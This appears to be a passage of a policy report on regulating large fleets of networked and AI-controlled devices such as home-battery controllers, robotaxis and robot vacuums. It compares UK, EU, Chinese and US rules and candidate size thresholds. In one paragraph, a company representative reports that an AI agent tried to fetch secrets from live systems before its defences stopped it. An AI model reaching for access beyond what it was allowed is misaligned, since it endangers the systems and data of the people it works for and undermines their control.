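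AI was a late addition to the Bill. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament on 12 October that the government would create a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) also promised to consider how the Bill could protect essential services against new threats. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that a week later the government tabled an amendment to help it learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, and that consultation and further legislation are to follow.

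The Bill's clause on AI lets the government gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident. In the opinion article *Cyber security*, Miller, from the company HelmGuard, objects that nobody can lose oversight they never had. He describes an agent at HelmGuard that tried to fetch secrets from the company's live systems before its defences stopped the agent. Because no incident followed, the company would not have to report such an attempt. He also recounts that when an MP asked in the Commons for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to the MP.

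His point about near misses is strong for fleets. In the beta-factor model, an operator might go decades before its first fleet-wide failure, so near misses would be most of the available evidence. But a duty to report every odd action by an agent would overwhelm the regulator with trivial cases. A narrower duty could cover any unauthorised command that reached, or nearly reached, more than a set number of devices.

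### What other rules cover and miss

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act treats AI in critical infrastructure as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers of such systems must assess risks, keep records and design the system so that a person can monitor, overrule and stop it. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU has delayed them until December 2027.

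It is uncertain whether a fleet controller would count as a safety component. The Act's definition includes components whose failure endangers people or property, which could describe the software that dispatches 100,000 batteries. But the Act's introductory text describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure and are not needed for it to function, such as water-pressure monitors. A dispatch program does not fit that description well. The category has no size threshold. It also applies only to AI, so it would not cover 100,000 batteries that follow a fixed price rule. Driverless cars and many drones fall mostly under separate EU vehicle and aviation rules.

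The duty of human oversight is harder to apply to a fleet than to one machine. Even if a supplier provides a working stop button, one person could be responsible for 100,000 devices and have no way of telling which to stop. The Act requires oversight to match the risk but sets no staffing ratio.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies whether or not AI is involved. From 11 December 2027, new connected products must have secure default settings and receive security updates, normally for at least five years. The Act also covers a manufacturer's remote servers if the product needs them to work, so it addresses the factory passwords in Poland and the type of server flaw that exposed DJI's vacuums. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any flaw that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. But the main duties are the same whether a product has 500 buyers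 or 5 million, though some types of product face stricter checks. The Act also excludes most road vehicles.

Another EU law, the NIS2 directive, already covers many companies that manage flexible demand or storage. It generally applies to companies with at least 50 staff or a similar financial size. These thresholds are a poor measure of a fleet's size, because a company with 30 employees and good software can control hundreds of megawatts. Member states can include smaller companies that they consider critical, but they first have to identify them.

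#### China and California

China's response to the Wuhan outage was broad but gave other companies little information. The national halt on new permits, reported in late April 2026, stopped fleets from growing but left existing permits in place. The draft safety standard on lost connections followed in June, and Apollo Go's cars returned to parts of Wuhan in August. The halt also applied to companies whose cars had not failed, and because no cause had been published, they could not tell what they needed to fix.

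California has more precise powers. Its motor vehicle department issues permits for driverless cars, and its utilities commission decides whether they can carry paying passengers. In August 2023 the department had Cruise halve its fleet in San Francisco after one of the company's cars collided with a fire engine. That October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits after another of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian. Both actions applied to the fleet, although each followed an accident involving one car.

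Since July 2026, California's emergency officials have also been able to order a company to keep its cars out of a named area. The company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. This is a very direct form of fleet-level oversight, and an early order would probably have helped firefighters during San Francisco's blackout. It would do less for cars already stuck at dark junctions, since a car that is waiting for help can't follow an instruction to leave.

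#### American state laws and joint guidance

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 limits the state's power to restrict the use of computers, but it also requires companies that let AI control critical infrastructure to have a risk management policy. The policy could cover fleet-wide failures, though the law does not specifically require this. The law refers to critical infrastructure facilities, and it is doubtful whether batteries in thousands of garages make up a facility.

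California's SB 53, also passed in 2025, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, which the law defines as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A fleet operator that rents such a model has no duty under this law, even though it knows much more than the developer about the machines it runs.

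North America's security standards for the main electricity grid already apply a 300-megawatt threshold to automatic load-shedding systems under common control, but they generally don't cover companies that dispatch home batteries. Sunrun and Tesla together delivered 745 megawatts in October. Under a British-style threshold, each company would have to be checked separately, using the rated power of all its batteries.

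National cyber agencies have issued advice that applies more directly to AI controllers. In December 2025, agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain and other countries published joint guidance on AI in industrial control systems. They warned against letting language models make safety decisions and recommended that operators make sure people can intervene. Joint guidance on AI agents followed in 2026, advising organisations to start with low-risk tasks and give an agent no more access than it needs. Following this advice would limit many of the failures in the shop trials. But it is voluntary, and companies that leave factory passwords in place are probably less likely to read it.

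### The case for oversight of the whole fleet

The main argument for specific oversight is that individually safe devices can be dangerous when they all respond to the same command. A 7-kilowatt charger can pass every product test and still be one of 43,000 that together pose a danger. Testing each charger more thoroughly would not help, because the danger comes from the number switched together. A regulator that checks only devices could approve all 43,000 without examining the system that controls them.

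The same problem can arise across companies. Ten companies controlling 250 megawatts each would control 2,500 megawatts in total, but none would reach Britain's threshold. If all ten rented the same control platform, one fault in it could affect all 2,500 megawatts. DESNZ warns that shared platforms among large load controllers increase the risk from tampered software. A list of the companies' shared suppliers would reveal this dependence, which a count of each company's devices would not show.

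Responsibility for one fleet may also be divided among several regulators. A robotaxi company with 4,000 cars and enough chargers for all of them could draw 200 megawatts if every car charged at once at 50 kilowatts. A transport regulator would examine how the cars drive, an energy regulator how they charge, and a city how they affect its streets. One faulty update could cause problems in all three areas, but each regulator would receive a report only on its own.

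The economic argument is that operators do not pay the full cost of a wide failure. Suppose a careful staged rollout costs an operator £1 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a fleet-wide failure from 4% to 1%. A failure would cost the operator £10 million and everyone else £190 million. The operator's expected saving is £300,000 a year (0.03 × £10 million), so the rollout loses money. Society's expected saving is £6 million a year (0.03 × £200 million), so the rollout is worthwhile overall.

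Operators do sometimes suffer large losses. Apollo Go lost months of business in Wuhan, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis about a year after California suspended its permits. These losses must make other companies more careful. But much of the pressure came from officials who had the power to stop or suspend a service, so the examples support oversight at least as much as they support relying on the market. Lawsuits could also make operators pay for the harm they cause others, though it is hard to claim compensation for an hour lost in a traffic jam or to recover £190 million from a small company.

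No attacker is known to have used a load controller against a grid, and this is the weakest part of the case. DESNZ acknowledges that there are no real examples in Britain or abroad, so it based its proposals on hypothetical attacks. Regulating before there is evidence of harm is defensible for a rule that mainly requires ordinary security and reporting, but not for a limit on how many chargers a company may control.

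### RAND's call for dedicated institutions

Vermeer and colleagues go further and want dedicated institutions with authority over how robots are deployed. They think this work should start now, while designs and standards are still easy to change. Once millions of robots are in use, manufacturers and owners will have formed habits around the designs and standards already in place.

Under RAND's proposal, manufacturers would have to justify each ability they wanted to give a robot beyond those its job requires. Regulators would need standards for judging these requests, as well as laboratories for testing robots, especially foreign ones. Restrictions would also depend on location. A robot vacuum would normally be allowed in homes and offices but not in military command centres, where the harm from spying could far outweigh the benefit of cleaning. The proposal also includes liability for manufacturers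 and sellers and a ban on weapons on civilian robots.

The proposal is much clearer about why such institutions are needed than about what they would look like. It does not specify how large a fleet must be to come under supervision, or whether one agency should cover cars, drones and household robots together. It describes weighing a robot's economic value against a small chance of a very large disaster as a central task, but does not explain how an agency would do this.

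RAND cites American aviation and financial regulation as precedents, though it admits they are imperfect. The aviation examples support creating specialised bodies better than they support acting early. In 1958, Congress created the agency that became the Federal Aviation Administration, two years after a collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon killed 128 people. It created the Transportation Security Administration after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Both times, legislators knew what kind of disaster they wanted to prevent, whereas a robotics agency founded today would have to guess what kind to prepare for.

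The most useful precedent is probably the separation of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, from the bodies that make the rules. An investigator that did not approve a fleet does not have to defend its own earlier decision. Countries could create an independent investigator for fleet failures long before they agree on which abilities a robot should have, and without relying on forecasts about advanced AI. It could already have investigated the failures in Wuhan and San Francisco.

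### Objections and replies

Many officials see no need for anything new because sector regulators already exist. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* describes a proposal by Lord Birt, a member of the House of Lords, for a single Office for Cyber Resilience. He thinks the Bill is too narrow because it covers only 12 infrastructure sectors. The government rejects a single regulator. According to Westminster Brief, it told Parliament in a debate on the Bill, "We regulate only where we must." The government has a point, since an engineer who understands grid frequency may know nothing about robotaxi braking, and a general office would have to hire experts in each.

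Fleet-level oversight does not require a new general regulator. DESNZ and Ofgem would run Britain's load-control regime themselves, and California's existing agencies can already restrict a whole fleet. Sector regulators lack a way to find causes that cross their boundaries. A shared register of the main cloud services, control platforms and software suppliers behind large fleets would help, and would cost much less than a new agency. It would also be a valuable target for intruders, so it would need good protection.

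Another objection is that companies will split to stay below a threshold. A load controller with 310 megawatts could divide its customers between two subsidiaries with 155 each. Under DESNZ's proposal, this would fail if both subsidiaries used one outside platform with authority to alter or time the commands, because the platform would itself control 310 megawatts. It might succeed if each subsidiary ran its own copy of the same software. Companies would also gain less by splitting because they would still need a lighter licence below the threshold.

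Splitting is not always evasion. If the two halves really have separate controllers, passwords and update schedules, one intruder or bad update can no longer reach all 310 megawatts, and preventing that is the purpose of the rule. A regulator should therefore focus more on how much a single fault could affect than on how many companies own the devices.

The objection about abuse of power is more serious. An official who can stop every robotaxi in a district can also keep people away from a protest or trap them near it. Participants in RAND's exercises worried about civil rights when they discussed shut-off switches. Critics have similar concerns about the British Bill, which would let a minister order specific security measures on national security grounds. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that a new clause would give the government very broad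 discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

The best reply is that a law can require every operator to have a tested way of halting part of its fleet without letting officials order a halt at will. Officials could do so only for a stated emergency, in a limited area and for a few hours. The operator would carry out the order, so no government office would hold a key that thieves could steal. A public record and a later court review would discourage misuse, though they would come too late for anyone whom an unlawful order had already stranded. Britain's load-control duties don't include a shutdown switch, so this objection is no reason to reject them.

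Finally, restrictions can deprive people of useful services. Flexible demand reduces the need for new power stations, and Waymo's own studies report that its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers on the same roads. If those studies are right, a rule that halved its fleet to prevent traffic jams could cause more injuries than it avoided.

The cost depends heavily on the type of rule. The British government's central estimate for the cost of regulating load controllers is £40 million over ten years (range £27 million to £64 million), with about 11 companies covered at first. Much of this is extra security spending, roughly £180,000 to £210,000 per company each year. For a company just over the threshold, with 43,000 home chargers, that is between £4 and £5 per charger per year. These estimates rest on a 2023 market analysis and may be too low, but the costs are small compared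 with those of banning a service. RAND's restrictions on robots' abilities would be far more expensive, as its researchers admit, so they need much stronger evidence.

### What should trigger the rules

Any threshold has to measure something, and the choice can matter more than the exact number. Consider an invented company that operates four groups of devices in one large city:

- 40,000 home chargers of 7 kilowatts, or 280 megawatts in total
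- 400 depot chargers of 50 kilowatts, or 20 megawatts
- 1,000 robotaxis, each weighing two tonnes and limited to 50 kilometres an hour
- 50,000 robot vacuums, each weighing 4 kilograms

The table shows how four possible triggers would apply to this fleet. The 300-megawatt threshold is Britain's, and the others are invented. The fleet would meet all four, but the company could avoid each one with a single change.

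| Trigger | Threshold | The fleet's total | An easy way to escape | Effect on the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device count | 50,000 devices | 91,400 | Sell the vacuums | Almost none for the grid or the roads |
| Total power | 300 MW | 300 MW | Give one depot charger to a separate operator | Almost none |
| Kinetic energy at top speed | 100 megajoules | 193 megajoules | Limit the robotaxis to 35 km/h | Milder collisions, but the same traffic jams |
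| Degree of autonomy | 10,000 devices that choose their own route | 51,000 | Have a central computer choose the routes | Possibly worse, as every device then needs its connection |

A device count is easy to check, but it counts a vacuum the same as a car. More than half of this company's devices are vacuums, and all 50,000 vacuums moving at once have less than a twentieth of the kinetic energy of one robotaxi. A count is still somewhat useful for privacy, because each vacuum with a camera can expose one home.

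Total power works well as a measure for the grid because the disturbance grows with the number of megawatts that switch together, and manufacturers print the power rating on each appliance. A company can escape any sharp threshold by shedding the few devices that put it over, but lighter duties just below the threshold, like those in Britain's licence, make this less worthwhile. Power is of little use for judging how robotaxis behave on the road, and in this example only their chargers count towards the total.

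Kinetic energy measures how badly a moving machine could hurt someone, and an inspector can calculate it from the machine's weight and top speed. Limiting the robotaxis to 35 kilometres an hour cuts the total to 94.5 megajoules and makes people safer. But in the robotaxi failures in Wuhan and San Francisco, the cars had stopped, so their kinetic energy was zero. A trigger based on kinetic energy alone would miss fleet failures like these.

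Autonomy is the weakest trigger for supervision because people disagree about how to measure it, and an autonomy threshold would exclude the 40,000 home chargers that account for most of the company's power. It is more useful for deciding which duties apply to a fleet already under supervision. For example, a controller that learns from data needs tests in unfamiliar conditions, while a fixed price rule needs a check that thousands of devices will not all switch in the same second.

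No single number captures the harm this company could cause, so a regulator would do better to use a separate measure for each kind. For the grid, the measure would be how much power one command could switch. For roads, it would be how many vehicles one fault could stop in the same district, which would put all 1,000 robotaxis in scope however slowly they moved. Operators would have to work out both figures by tracing which devices share a controller, an update system or a cloud service. Few publish such figures, and some may never have calculated them.
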